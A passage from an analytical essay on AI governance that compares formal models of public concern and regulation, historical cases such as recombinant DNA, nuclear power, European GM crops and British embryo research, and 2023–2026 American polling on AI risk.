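| Grow by 50% a year | 38 | 114 | 865 |

Faster lawmaking would slow the gap's growth but could not stop it. Even if policy closed the gap each year, that year's new capabilities would open a larger one. Whether each year adds more demand than the last depends on what people notice as well as on the technology, because a large technical advance that nobody notices adds no demand.

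Government can also react too strongly. If policy moves by two and a half times the gap each year and 15 is still added to the gap annually, a gap of 10 becomes 0, then 15, then −7.5, then about 26. A negative gap means people want less regulation than they have. The swings keep widening, so a legislature that is trying to give people what they want can repeatedly overshoot and undershoot after a moderate disturbance.

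### Sudden changes in attention

The thermostat example assumes that politicians do something every year. The political economist Anthony Downs described a less patient public in a 1972 essay, which *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) reproduces in part. He divided public attention to a problem into five stages. In the first, experts worry about the problem while most people ignore it. In the second, a dramatic event alarms the public, but people are confident that society can solve the problem quickly. In the third, they gradually learn how much a solution would require, including what they would have to give up. In the fourth, they become discouraged or bored and turn to a newer issue. In the fifth, the problem gets only occasional attention, though agencies and programs created during the alarm usually survive.

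Downs thought an issue was likely to go through this cycle if it harmed only a minority, the arrangements behind it benefited a majority or a powerful minority, and it wasn't exciting in itself. AI catastrophe fits the first two conditions fairly well, because few people have suffered serious harm so far and many people gain from AI products. It fits the third badly, since AI keeps producing new and surprising things. Downs also believed that conditions were usually much worse before the public noticed a problem than afterward. With AI, the danger may be greatest after attention has faded, so public boredom would do more harm than it did with many of the problems he had in mind.

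*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested part of this using 2,071 changes in the structure of the US federal government between 1933 and 1982. Nearly every policy area had a clear peak decade of activity, which came either during the peak of public concern or just after it. In the areas where the researchers could compare the two periods, activity averaged 66% higher after the peak decade than before it. These figures support Downs's view that the effects of public alarm outlast the alarm itself, although the earlier period covered only seven years for some areas, and creating or reorganizing an agency does not prove that policy improved.

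The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones explain why policy can stay the same for years and then change quickly, a pattern they call punctuated equilibrium. *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (1991), the proposal for their 1993 book *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*, describes how an industry and friendly officials can control a policy for decades. This control depends on a favorable public image and on keeping decisions within a few institutions. If the image worsens, other institutions step in, which damages the image further and brings in still more institutions.

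Baumgartner and Jones (2000), in *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, add that policymakers prefer to work on issues where they expect success. Suppose each legislator values a new AI law at 10, and working on it takes effort worth 3. The effort is worthwhile only if the law has more than a 30% chance of passing. If every legislator puts the chance at 20%, nobody works on it. A scandal that raises their estimates to 35% can make them all start at once, even if none of them cares more about AI than before. Widespread unease could therefore have little effect for years and then suddenly produce a law.

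A small change to the thermostat example produces this pattern. Suppose legislators do nothing until the gap reaches 100 and then close it completely. If 15 is added to the gap each year, it passes 100 in the seventh year. The arrangement looks calm for the first six years, even though the gap is growing. If the additions start at 15 and grow by 50% a year, legislators act in the fourth year.

Institutions contribute to the delay. Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues (2009), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective*, found that resistance to change increased at later stages of policymaking in the United States, Belgium and Denmark. A government may therefore discuss AI for a long time before it changes a law. Baumgartner and Jones argue that when change comes, legislators tend to build new institutions around the one aspect of the problem that has their attention. A law written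 after a cyberattack might neglect biological weapons, and the agency enforcing it could keep that narrow focus for years.

Punctuated equilibrium explains events more easily than it predicts them. The theory fits years of inaction whether or not a burst of change has followed yet. It gives a good reason to doubt that a calm period shows stability, but it doesn't predict when the calm will end.

### Races between developers

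Rivalry can weaken restraint even among developers who understand the danger. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled this in *Racing to the Precipice*, first circulated in 2013. In their model, several teams race to build a very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1, but safety slows it down. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability of avoiding disaster.

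The result depends on the teams' enmity, which is how much they mind losing to a rival that builds AI safely. At an enmity of 0, a team values a rival's safe success as much as its own, and at 1 it considers that success as bad as a disaster. When two teams know each other's capabilities, the highest safety level the leader can maintain is its lead in capability divided by the enmity, capped at 1.

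If the leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the highest safety level the leader can sustain is 0.4. If it chose 0.5, its rival could overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3, which would give the rival almost a 30% chance of a safe victory. Letting the leader win would be worth only 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the rival, so the rival would overtake. With enmity at 1, the leader can sustain a safety level of only 0.2, leaving an 80% chance of disaster.

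Risk-awareness can therefore fall even though every team in this model still knows it would lose everything in a disaster. In the forestalling model, the public needs to see what precautions firms take, but in this model, knowing exactly how close rivals are can make teams cut safety. Disclosure rules may therefore work better if they reveal a developer's precautions but not how far ahead its technology is.

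The race model assumes a single winner and leaves out voters and regulators, so it exaggerates the pressure on companies that can share a market. Its clearest lesson is that cautious developers may need rules that bind their competitors.

### Regulators and users who copy what pays

Evolutionary game theory assumes that people copy others who are doing better, rather than all calculating the best move, so successful behavior spreads. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to three groups: users, who decide whether to adopt AI; developers, who decide whether to follow safety rules; and regulators, who decide whether to enforce those rules.

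In the basic model, enforcement costs regulators money and brings them no benefit, so they gradually stop enforcing the rules. Developers then save money by ignoring the rules, and heavier penalties don't deter them because nobody imposes them. Users keep adopting AI if even an unsafe product benefits them, and avoid it if they expect harm.

Alalawi and colleagues tried two remedies, one of which was to reward regulators for catching unsafe developers. If enforcement costs 1 and each catch brings a net reward of 4, regulators gain by enforcing only while more than a quarter of developers are unsafe, assuming everyone uses AI. If enforcement pushes the unsafe share below that level, regulators catch too few violations to make enforcing worthwhile.

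The other remedy is for users to refuse AI when regulators have a bad reputation. Regulators in the model receive funding only when people adopt AI, so they have a reason to keep enforcing even when every developer complies. For developers, following the rules pays if

penalty × share of users who trust conditionally × share of regulators who enforce > cost of compliance.

If the penalty is three times the cost of compliance, the product of the two shares must exceed one-third. Two shares of 60% are enough (0.36), but two of 50% are not (0.25). The good outcome can therefore recover from a small disturbance. After a large loss of trust, both regulators and developers may stop trying, which gives users no reason to return. This result supports the claim's middle position more directly than the other models' results do, because users neither trust AI blindly nor refuse it regardless of what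 regulators do.

Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, modeled users who deal with a developer repeatedly and incur a cost each time they check its behavior. They define trust as checking less often. The model has three long-run outcomes: unsafe AI that nobody adopts, unsafe AI that many people adopt, and safe AI that many people adopt. The safe outcome requires penalties greater than the extra cost of safety and a checking cost low enough that users keep checking at least occasionally.

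In these models, complacency can develop when nearly all developers are safe, because users who never check do slightly better than those who do, and others copy them. Suppose a developer earns 10 from each user over ten rounds, safety costs 2 and the penalty for unsafe AI is 1. A safe developer earns 8. An unsafe one earns 9 from a user who never checks, but only 0.9 from one who checks every round and leaves after the first. Unsafe development becomes more profitable once about 88% of users have stopped checking. With a penalty of 3, it would never be more profitable.

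Bashir and colleagues assume that developers are either always safe or always unsafe, which leaves out the obvious danger that a developer earns trust and then cuts corners. In both evolutionary models, users also protect themselves by refusing a product. That makes sense for an unreliable chatbot, but it would not protect them from an engineered pandemic. For catastrophic risks, the public's equivalent is political action, which is slower and requires many people to act together.

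*Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) puts language models in the roles of user, developer and regulator. Such simulations can test more complicated behavior than simple copying, but they are a poor substitute for evidence about voters or company executives.

### How the predictions differ after a warning event

The models' predictions differ most clearly on what should follow a warning event. If developers tighten their own policies and the campaign for a law then weakens, that would fit forestalling. If demand for more regulation falls only after a law passes, the thermostat model fits better. A sudden rush of bills would favor punctuated equilibrium, especially if legislators' expectations changed more than voters' opinions. More than one of these processes can operate at once, since a developer can offer restraint to one legislature while another is already rushing to act.

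| Model | Key assumption | Expected reaction to a warning event | Main way out of the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forestalling | The public can see voluntary restraint | Developers restrain themselves more and a law becomes less likely | Restraint shrinks as concern fades, or developers fight a highly organized public |
| Thermostat | People notice changes in policy | Rules tighten and demand for more then falls | Capabilities grow faster than policy can respond |
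| Issue-attention cycle | Issues compete for limited attention | Alarm produces new agencies, then interest fades | The public loses interest |
| Punctuated equilibrium | Policymakers act when they expect others to act | Either little changes or many act at once | A sudden burst of rules, perhaps aimed too narrowly |
| Race | Safety slows a developer down | Developers slow down only if rivals do too | Developers cut safety despite knowing the danger |
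| Evolutionary games | People copy whatever pays | Users check more and unsafe developers lose business | Users or regulators stop checking |

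## What happened with earlier technologies

The formal models give different predictions about what follows a warning event, and most of AI's aftermath has yet to happen. Four older technologies have longer records: recombinant DNA, nuclear power, genetically modified crops and human embryo research. Each worried part of the public and was eventually restricted in some way. The cases differ in how worried insiders were, what changed people's minds, and whether the restrictions did any good or lasted.

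### Recombinant DNA: scientists who stopped themselves

Recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different organisms, is the closest match to the claim because the people developing the technique were the first to warn about it.

In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was planning to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another researcher, Robert Pollack, called to object, and Berg postponed that part of the work. By 1973 other scientists had found an easy way to splice DNA. Participants at a conference that summer voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. They also voted, by a narrow majority, to publish their request, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, an agency that advised Congress on science.

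In July 1974 a committee led by Berg asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One kind could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumors, to DNA that can copy itself. The committee had no power to enforce its request, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as universally observed.

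About 150 molecular biologists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center in California, to decide how to restart recombinant DNA research. Donald Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) describes days of technical argument and an evening when lawyers explained who might be liable for an accident. On the last morning, only four or five people voted against a statement that let most experiments resume, with stricter containment for those that seemed more dangerous. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of the research, adopted the statement the next day as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. Fredrickson became NIH director later that year.

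The full NIH guidelines followed in June 1976 and were stricter than the Asilomar statement. They set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice up to airlocks and showers on leaving. They also set three levels of biological containment, which relied on bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. At the middle level, scientists could expect only about one bacterium in 100 million to survive. The guidelines prohibited some experiments. A laboratory that broke the rules could lose its NIH money, but private companies followed the guidelines only by choice.

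### The public became worried as scientists calmed down

The scientists left Asilomar believing they had reassured the public, but according to Time's *Doomsday*, newspapers that had paid little attention to the subject began printing frightening headlines. Senator Edward Kennedy objected that the participants had been making public policy in private, as *Germ Line Gene Editing* recounts.

The best-known fight took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for the research. Mayor Alfred Vellucci suggested that scientists might create an incurable disease or even a monster. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) describes a packed hearing in June 1976 that ran until one in the morning. Two weeks later the city council voted for a three-month moratorium and a review board of local residents, including a nun, an engineer and a community activist.

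The board visited laboratories, heard 75 hours of testimony and deliberated for another 25. Its members then agreed unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules only slightly stricter than NIH's, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. The council turned almost all of the board's recommendations into law in February 1977. Vellucci's amendment to ban the research completely failed, Dalton reported at the time in *City Council Approves DNA Research*. One of the city's additions put representatives of laboratory technicians on the committees that oversaw the work.

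Alarm in Cambridge therefore produced a moderate law. The council had imposed a short moratorium, and the residents on the board used that time to learn about the subject. Cambridge Day credits the hearings with leading to the city's biotechnology boom, though companies had good reason to settle near Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology anyway. A city full of scientists may also be unusually good at this kind of deliberation.

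It is much harder to say how worried the rest of the country was. Hearings and headlines show the views of people who spoke up, not of the average voter. In a survey about a decade later, the Office of Technology Assessment (1987) found that 24% of the public both objected to humans interfering with nature and wished that nobody knew how to alter cells. That finding is consistent with national unease in the 1970s but doesn't prove there was any.

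The timing fits the claim poorly because the experts' worry and the public's hardly overlapped. Concern among molecular biologists peaked in 1974, according to *Asilomar Goes Underground*, and Cambridge acted just as scientists seemed to be reaching agreement. By the time politicians were ready to write laws, the experts who had first asked for caution were lobbying against them. By 1977 Berg was traveling the country to argue against new restrictions. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, called the moratorium "a silly emotional response".

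### Why Congress passed nothing

Members of Congress introduced at least 12 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 and 1978. Kennedy's bill would have created a national commission, with a majority of nonscientists, to license laboratories. It would also have sent out inspectors and fined scientists up to $10,000 a day for each violation, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*. Johnson (1982) records in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* that two major bills passed committee, one in each house, but neither reached a floor vote.

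The Office of Technology Assessment attributes this partly to NIH, which had given its advisory committee more responsibilities and a wider range of members. Scientists also lobbied hard, and they had new evidence. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist who had called for tighter restrictions in 1974, ran experiments on K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, and concluded that its use posed no danger to people. In June 1977, infectious-disease experts meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, found the alleged hazards unsubstantiated. Other experiments suggested that DNA sometimes moves between very different organisms in nature, so the technique was less novel than it had seemed.

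People who wanted a law disagreed sharply about preemption, or whether federal rules should override stricter local ones. Harvard lobbied for preemption, then withdrew its support from a House bill when an amendment weakened the preemption language.

The forestalling model explains only part of this, because it assumes that people already know about a danger when they judge whether voluntary restraint is enough. Few outsiders had thought about recombinant DNA until its inventors stopped using it. The moratorium drew their attention to it and so helped create demand for a law. Later self-regulation helped reduce that demand.

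### How the rules loosened

Fredrickson wrote in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that within six months the guidelines clearly needed revision, but they stayed practically frozen for two and a half years. NIH had included no procedure for revising them, and it had to deal with environmental law, two lawsuits and several rounds of public hearings.

The revised guidelines took effect in January 1979. They exempted many experiments, reduced containment requirements for others and included a procedure for further changes. In return, the public gained more seats on the committees. In January 1980 NIH relaxed the rules for many experiments with K-12, which about 80% of studies used, and in July 1981 it exempted K-12 research entirely. Some scientists wanted to make the rest of the guidelines voluntary. The advisory committee instead voted 17 to 3 in 1982 for a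 version that remained mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

Barnett's argument about AI left open whether governments would relax rules that proved too strict. This case shows that they can under favorable conditions, although even then the correction took years. The conditions were favorable because officials were revising guidelines instead of a statute, researchers could test the risk directly, and the agency in charge existed to promote the research.

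The National Academies' *Historical Overview of Nucleic Acid Biotechnology* concludes that many of the feared laboratory risks were greatly overestimated or nonexistent. With hindsight, the rules prevented little harm and delayed some valuable work. Fredrickson argued in 1991 that it is unfair to judge the rules this way, because nobody at Asilomar could have known that the risks were overestimated. If scientists in 1974 had seen even a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that would kill a million people, the expected loss would have been 1,000 lives. Pausing two kinds of experiment for about seven months would have been a small sacrifice to reduce that loss. The delay after the Falmouth meeting is harder to defend, because the rules stayed the same even though the evidence had changed.

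Also, the alternative to the guidelines may have been local bans rather than complete freedom. Fredrickson said that opponents in several communities were threatening to obtain local regulation or prohibition if federal standards didn't arrive quickly. Scientists were probably freer with the guidelines than without them.

The settlement didn't hold when researchers sought to test organisms outside the laboratory. In 1983 NIH approved an outdoor test of bacteria that researchers had altered to reduce frost damage to crops. A federal court blocked the test the next year because NIH had not properly considered the environmental effects, and an appeals court kept the block in place until NIH did so. *Taking responsibility*, a reassessment for Asilomar's 50th anniversary, argues that this style of self-government protected scientists' independence at first but eventually caused distrust.

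### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

Berg and his colleagues became worried before anything had gone wrong, whereas American nuclear operators mostly became worried afterward. According to Wallace's *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* (2011), the country's plants had run for about 400 reactor-years before 1979 without a major accident (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). Industry leaders later admitted, in a Nuclear Regulatory Commission transcript, that they had "equated safety with compliance with regulation". In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees, who conducted more than 100 interviews, describes the safety practices of the time as appalling. Some of the public was already uneasy, and protesters had opposed plants such as Seabrook in New Hampshire.

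On March 28, 1979, mechanical failure and human error caused a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Little radiation escaped, but the accident badly damaged public confidence. Within months the utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants, train staff and share lessons from mistakes. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) credits the idea to a panel that President Jimmy Carter appointed. But INPO's directors said that people in the industry already saw the need in April and May, and the National Academies attribute the recommendation to an industry committee. The industry's version suggests that the utilities created INPO partly because they feared for the whole industry, and not just because of government pressure.

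The utilities had good reason to police each other. An accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them, and federal law makes operators share the cost of a large accident. The nuclear advocate Devanney adds that a plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insurance. In the race model, developers cut safety because they fear a rival's success, but a nuclear utility had more to fear from an accident at a rival's plant. Most utilities also sold power in separate areas, so they lost few customers by being careful.

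Every American utility with a nuclear plant still belongs to INPO, and the country has had no comparable accident since 1979. About 100 reactors have run for the 45 years since, or some 4,500 reactor-years. At the earlier rate of one major accident per 400 reactor-years, there would have been about eleven. That rate is very uncertain because it comes from a single accident, but a gap this large suggests real improvement. It is unclear how much of the improvement INPO caused, because federal inspectors also became stricter. The watchdog group POGO, however, accuses the federal regulator of letting significant problems fester for years.

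INPO's future depends on new companies joining. Camacho reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that several nuclear start-ups are reluctant to do so. When a presidential commission considered a similar body for oil drilling in 2010, its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said the body would have to supplement strong federal regulation.

### How much did regulation raise the cost of reactors?

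Wallace, a former nuclear executive, counts 100 canceled plants after Three Mile Island and 32 years without a new license. If safety rules were responsible, they went too far and did serious harm, because coal supplied much of the electricity those plants would have produced, and air pollution from coal kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does.

The accident was only one cause. Construction costs were already rising in the early 1970s, and utilities had begun canceling orders before 1979 because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. Critics of the regulators emphasize that new requirements often arrived during construction, forcing builders to redo finished work. Others blame poor management, unproductive labor and the American practice of designing nearly every plant differently. France built a series of standard designs and had much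 smaller cost increases.

These causes multiplied each other's effects, so there may be no single correct figure for regulation's share. Suppose a utility has borrowed and spent $1 billion on a plant when a new rule delays completion by five years. At 4% interest the delay adds about $220 million, and at 12%, closer to the rates of the early 1980s, it adds about $760 million. An analyst could attribute all $760 million to the rule, or most of it to high interest rates.

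The lesson for AI regulation is mainly about timing. A strict rule that builders know about in advance may cost much less than a milder one that changes halfway through a project, and alarm after an accident tends to cause such changes.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

The argument over releasing altered organisms went much further in Europe than in the United States. The first large shipments of genetically modified (GM) soybeans arrived in 1996, months after the British government admitted that "mad cow" disease had probably spread to people through beef. Officials had spent years saying beef was safe. When developers and official scientists gave similar assurances about GM food, many Europeans didn't believe them. Support for GM food fell in European surveys between 1996 and 1999, and supermarkets began removing it from their own-brand products.

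The moratorium that followed arose without a law, because a new crop needed enough votes from national governments to be approved and, from late 1998, new crops did not get them. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block approvals until the European Union had stricter rules on labeling and tracing GM products. The EU's own scientific advisers had found most of the products under review safe.

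Approvals resumed in May 2004, after the new labeling rules took effect. The United States, Canada and Argentina had challenged the delay at the World Trade Organization, and in 2006 a panel ruled that it had broken trade rules. But GM farming in Europe never recovered. The only GM crop that European farmers grow on any scale is a type of maize that the EU approved before the halt. In 2015 the EU let individual countries ban GM cultivation even when EU scientists considered a crop safe, and more than half of them did.

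Judged by safety alone, this regulation was excessive. In 2010 the European Commission reviewed more than 130 research projects it had funded and concluded that GM crops were not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred ones. The regulation also harmed poorer countries. In 2002 Zambia refused GM maize as food aid during a severe shortage, partly because it was worried about its exports to Europe. But many opponents had concerns besides safety. They disliked giving a few companies control over seeds, and they saw few benefits for shoppers in crops that mainly helped farmers. Labeling met some of those objections, whether or not it made food safer.

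Developers who believe their product is safe can therefore face long-lasting restrictions if people have stopped trusting official assurances. Under the thermostat model, demand for restrictions falls once government supplies them. In this case, the EU met the formal demand for labels and tracing, but most countries still kept the crops out of their fields.

### Human embryo research in Britain

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilization, was born in 1978. Her birth forced Britain to decide what scientists could do with human embryos outside the body. In 1982 the government appointed a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock. Two years later it recommended that a new authority license all research on these embryos and that nobody keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilization. At about 15 days the first trace of the future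 spinal cord appears, and an embryo can no longer split into twins.

The committee didn't claim to have discovered when a human life begins to matter, and three of its 16 members opposed any research on embryos. Warnock defended the 14-day limit partly on practical grounds. Everyone can count to 14, she argued, so scientists would know exactly what the law allowed and the public could see that there was a limit.

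The compromise nearly failed. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for a bill from Enoch Powell, a former minister, that would have stopped embryo research. Opponents blocked the bill by using parliamentary procedure to deny it enough time. Medical organizations then set up a voluntary licensing authority that applied Warnock's rules, while scientists and patients campaigned for the research. In 1990 the Commons voted 364 to 193 to allow it. The resulting law included the 14-day limit, and breaking it could be punished with prison.

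This case comes closest to what the claim predicts. Researchers accepted a firm limit, much of the public was uneasy, and officials had six years to turn a report into a law. But the researchers feared a total ban more than a catastrophe, and their voluntary licensing was partly meant to prevent a ban. The outcome also depended on luck, since a few more hours of debate in 1985 might have produced the ban.

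Britain's 14-day limit on embryo research has lasted more than three decades, even as later laws permitted new kinds of research. For most of that time, its survival was weak evidence of stability because the limit was easy to obey. Until 2016, scientists could rarely keep an embryo alive for much more than a week. Once laboratories could keep embryos alive for nearly 14 days, pressure to change the rule grew, and in late 2024 the country's regulator supported an extension to 28 days, which only Parliament can grant.

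Whether the limit is useful depends partly on moral judgments. People who think an embryo has full human rights consider the limit far too weak. But it allowed research that improved fertility treatment to continue, under a system that most of the public tolerated.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Insiders' concern | Public concern | What moved opinion | Main brake | Was it useful? | How long it lasted |
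|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | High in 1974, then falling | Alarm in Cambridge, unclear nationally | The scientists' own warning | Moratorium, then NIH guidelines | The pause probably was, given what people knew; the later delay was overshoot | Pause: about 7 months; strict rules: until about 1979 |
| Nuclear power | Low before 1979, high afterward | Unease, then alarm | Three Mile Island | INPO and stricter federal rules | INPO probably was; the effect on construction is disputed | INPO: more than 45 years |
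| GM crops in Europe | Low | Alarm | Mad cow disease and lost trust in officials | Halt to approvals, then labeling | Overshoot on safety grounds | Halt: about 6 years; little cultivation since |
| Embryo research in Britain | Moderate, mostly about a ban | Unease, with strong opposition from some | The first IVF birth and the 1985 bill | Licensing and a 14-day limit | Depends on moral views | More than 30 years |

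The middle combination doesn't appear to have been stable in any of these cases. Insiders and the public were seldom worried at the same time, and what one group did often changed how worried the other was. Permanent organizations, such as INPO and Britain's licensing authority, maintained the restraints that lasted longest. These restraints continued after public attention had moved elsewhere, as Downs expected of programs created during a period of alarm.

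Moderate rules also emerged where public concern was more intense. Cambridge adopted them after a frightening public debate, and Britain did so after the House of Commons voted for a ban. In both places, a delay gave people time to examine the details. Europe had a delay too, but its governments spent it negotiating over labels, which could not restore trust in the people vouching for the crops.

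### Why AI may be different

Four cases can't establish a general rule, especially when all four involve technologies that people noticed and argued about. Governments allowed leaded gasoline and asbestos to injure people for decades after doctors had warned of the harm. Including these two cases would make undershoot look much more common. Either would also serve as an example of an underregulated technology, which Barnett had difficulty naming.

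The DNA researchers had little to lose by stopping. Most worked at universities on public grants, and the moratorium covered only some of their experiments. Genentech, the first company to build a large business on the technique, was founded in 1976 and sold its shares to the public in October 1980, after NIH had relaxed many of the rules. If Genentech and several competitors had been worth billions of dollars in 1974, Berg's letter might have had much less effect. AI developers now face commercial pressure of that kind, and they don't depend on grants that a government agency can withdraw.

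AI also develops faster. The NIH issued its guidelines two years after the moratorium, and Britain passed its law eight years after appointing a committee. AI developers release several generations of models in that time. The 14-day rule lasted because the science approached that limit slowly, but a limit based on computing power can become outdated within a few years.

Finally, experience was a better guide to the danger of recombinant DNA than it is to the danger of AI. K-12 was the same strain in 1981 as in 1974, so each year of safe experiments was good evidence about the next. A new AI model may have abilities that its predecessors lacked, so years of safe use could reassure developers and voters about older models without showing that the next one is safe.

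## What surveys and survey experiments show

Experience with AI has not reassured Americans so far. More of them use chatbots than in 2024, and roughly a quarter use them daily, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Yet the share who feel more excited than concerned about AI has fallen from 18% to 9% since 2021. Pollsters also measure support for regulation and AI's rank among voters' priorities, which better indicate whether politicians have a reason to act.

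### How wording changes the result

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five American surveys from that year. All five used random samples, and in each, more people viewed AI negatively than positively. The size of the gap depended heavily on the question.

In Pew Research Center's June survey of 3,488 people, 37% chose the middle answer, "equally concerned and excited", and 9% gave a positive answer. In March, Quinnipiac University asked 1,397 adults whether AI would do more good or more harm in their daily lives. It offered no middle answer, and 34% expected more good while 55% expected more harm. Negative answers outnumbered positive ones by almost six to one in Pew's survey, but by only about 1.6 to one in Quinnipiac's. Some of this difference arises because Pew asks about feelings and Quinnipiac about expected effects.

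Strong feelings about AI are mostly negative. In an October 2026 Ipsos survey of 2,545 adults, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good". The 17% is probably a better guide than any of the larger figures to how many people might act on their concern.

Roser left out polls of people who sign up online to take surveys, because the results can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the same question to its randomly recruited panel, 3% agreed. YouGov, which has asked about human extinction since 2023, also polls people who sign up online. Its results are more reliable for tracking change over time than for measuring how many Americans hold a view.

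### Concern since 2023

Comparisons over time are most reliable when the same pollster repeats the same question. The yearly figures in Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) show that concern rose sharply in 2023 and has changed very little since. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes toward AI improved for two years and then cooled in 2026, especially among young adults.

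People don't feel they know more about AI, either. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 45% of adults thought they knew a great deal or a good amount about it in March 2026, compared with 47% in April 2025.

Fear of extinction has changed more than general concern about AI. In April 2023, 46% of the 20,810 adults surveyed by YouGov (2023) were very or somewhat concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race. When YouGov asked again that November, the figure was 43%. It was down to 36% by the end of 2024, in a YouGov survey that MarketingProfs summarized, but YouGov later reported that it rose again after March 2025.

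| Repeated question | Earlier results | Latest result shown |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew Research Center) | 38% (2022), 52% (2023), 51% (2024), 50% (2025) | 52% (June 2026; 3,488 adults) |
| More excited than concerned (Pew Research Center) | 15% (2022), 10% (2023), 11% (2024), 10% (2025) | 9% (June 2026) |
| AI will reduce the number of jobs (Gallup) | 73% (2025) | 79% (May 2026; 3,270 adults) |
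| Trust businesses' use of AI (Gallup) | 31% (2025) | 27% (May 2026) |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | 46% (April 2023; 20,810 adults), 43% (November 2023; 1,989 adults) | 36% (late 2024; 1,110 adults), rising after March 2025 |

The YouGov results are the only ones in the table that show concern falling sharply and then recovering. The ten-point drop is too large to be sampling error, which is about three points for the smallest of these surveys. The recovery slightly supports the idea that public concern corrects itself, because people who stopped worrying after the first shock of ChatGPT, or people like them, started worrying again. But nobody knows what caused the rise. If impressive new models caused it, concern would keep climbing as long as models kept improving, rather than returning to balance.

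### Concern about extinction and belief in it

Differences in question wording may explain most of the apparent surge in public concern about AI and human survival between June and September 2026. In early June, about 27% of voters thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. By late September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI's threat to human survival.

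| Date | What the pollster asked about | Share |
|---|---|---:|
| Late 2024 | Concern that AI will cause the end of the human race | 36% |
| May–June 2026 | Whether AI is likely to make humanity extinct | 27% |
| September 2026 | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

"Could potentially threaten" is a much weaker claim than "will cause" or "likely", and people can be concerned about a threat without expecting it to happen. Quinnipiac's 73% also combines 38% who were very concerned with 35% who were somewhat concerned. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) describes another poll from that month that also asked what AI could do rather than what it probably will do.

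Some of the fear isn't specific to AI. When YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming one, 41% of respondents were concerned, which is within the range it found when asking about AI.

When Quinnipiac asked Americans which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Rules against misuse, such as controls on AI help with weapons, may therefore be easier to explain to voters than rules to prevent loss of control over AI.

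### Support for regulation

By almost any measure, more people support regulating AI than are concerned about it. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 91% said it was important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, including 74% who said very important. Almost anyone can agree with that, because "guardrails" could mean anything from a label on a chatbot to a ban on training large models.

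Quinnipiac's other questions included a tradeoff. Requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development, had 86% support and 9% opposition. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reported that, when asked to choose, 81% put safety ahead of staying at the forefront of innovation and 14% put innovation first.

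Earlier polls found smaller majorities. A 2024 Pew survey cited in RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* found that 58% thought the government had not gone far enough in regulating AI, and 21% thought it had gone too far. Support for regulation may have grown between 2024 and 2026, but the polls' questions differ too much to measure any increase.

Most Americans don't want AI development to stop for good. Quinnipiac offered four positions on what companies should do, and 47% chose slowing down while 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a similar preference for slowing development over stopping it in a CBS News poll from the same month. Even the 30% chose a temporary halt rather than the permanent ban that Bostrom feared, though the halt might last a long time if nobody agreed on what counted as safe.

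Slower development is an abstract drawback, and support can shrink when people see a price. In a Politico poll cited in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 37% supported building a data center nearby, but only 23% did if it added $5 a month to people's energy bills, and 12% if it added $50. The poll asked about a building rather than a law, but a safety rule that made a popular AI service more expensive might lose supporters in the same way, and the 86% figure doesn't measure how many.

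### Whether unease became alarm in September 2026

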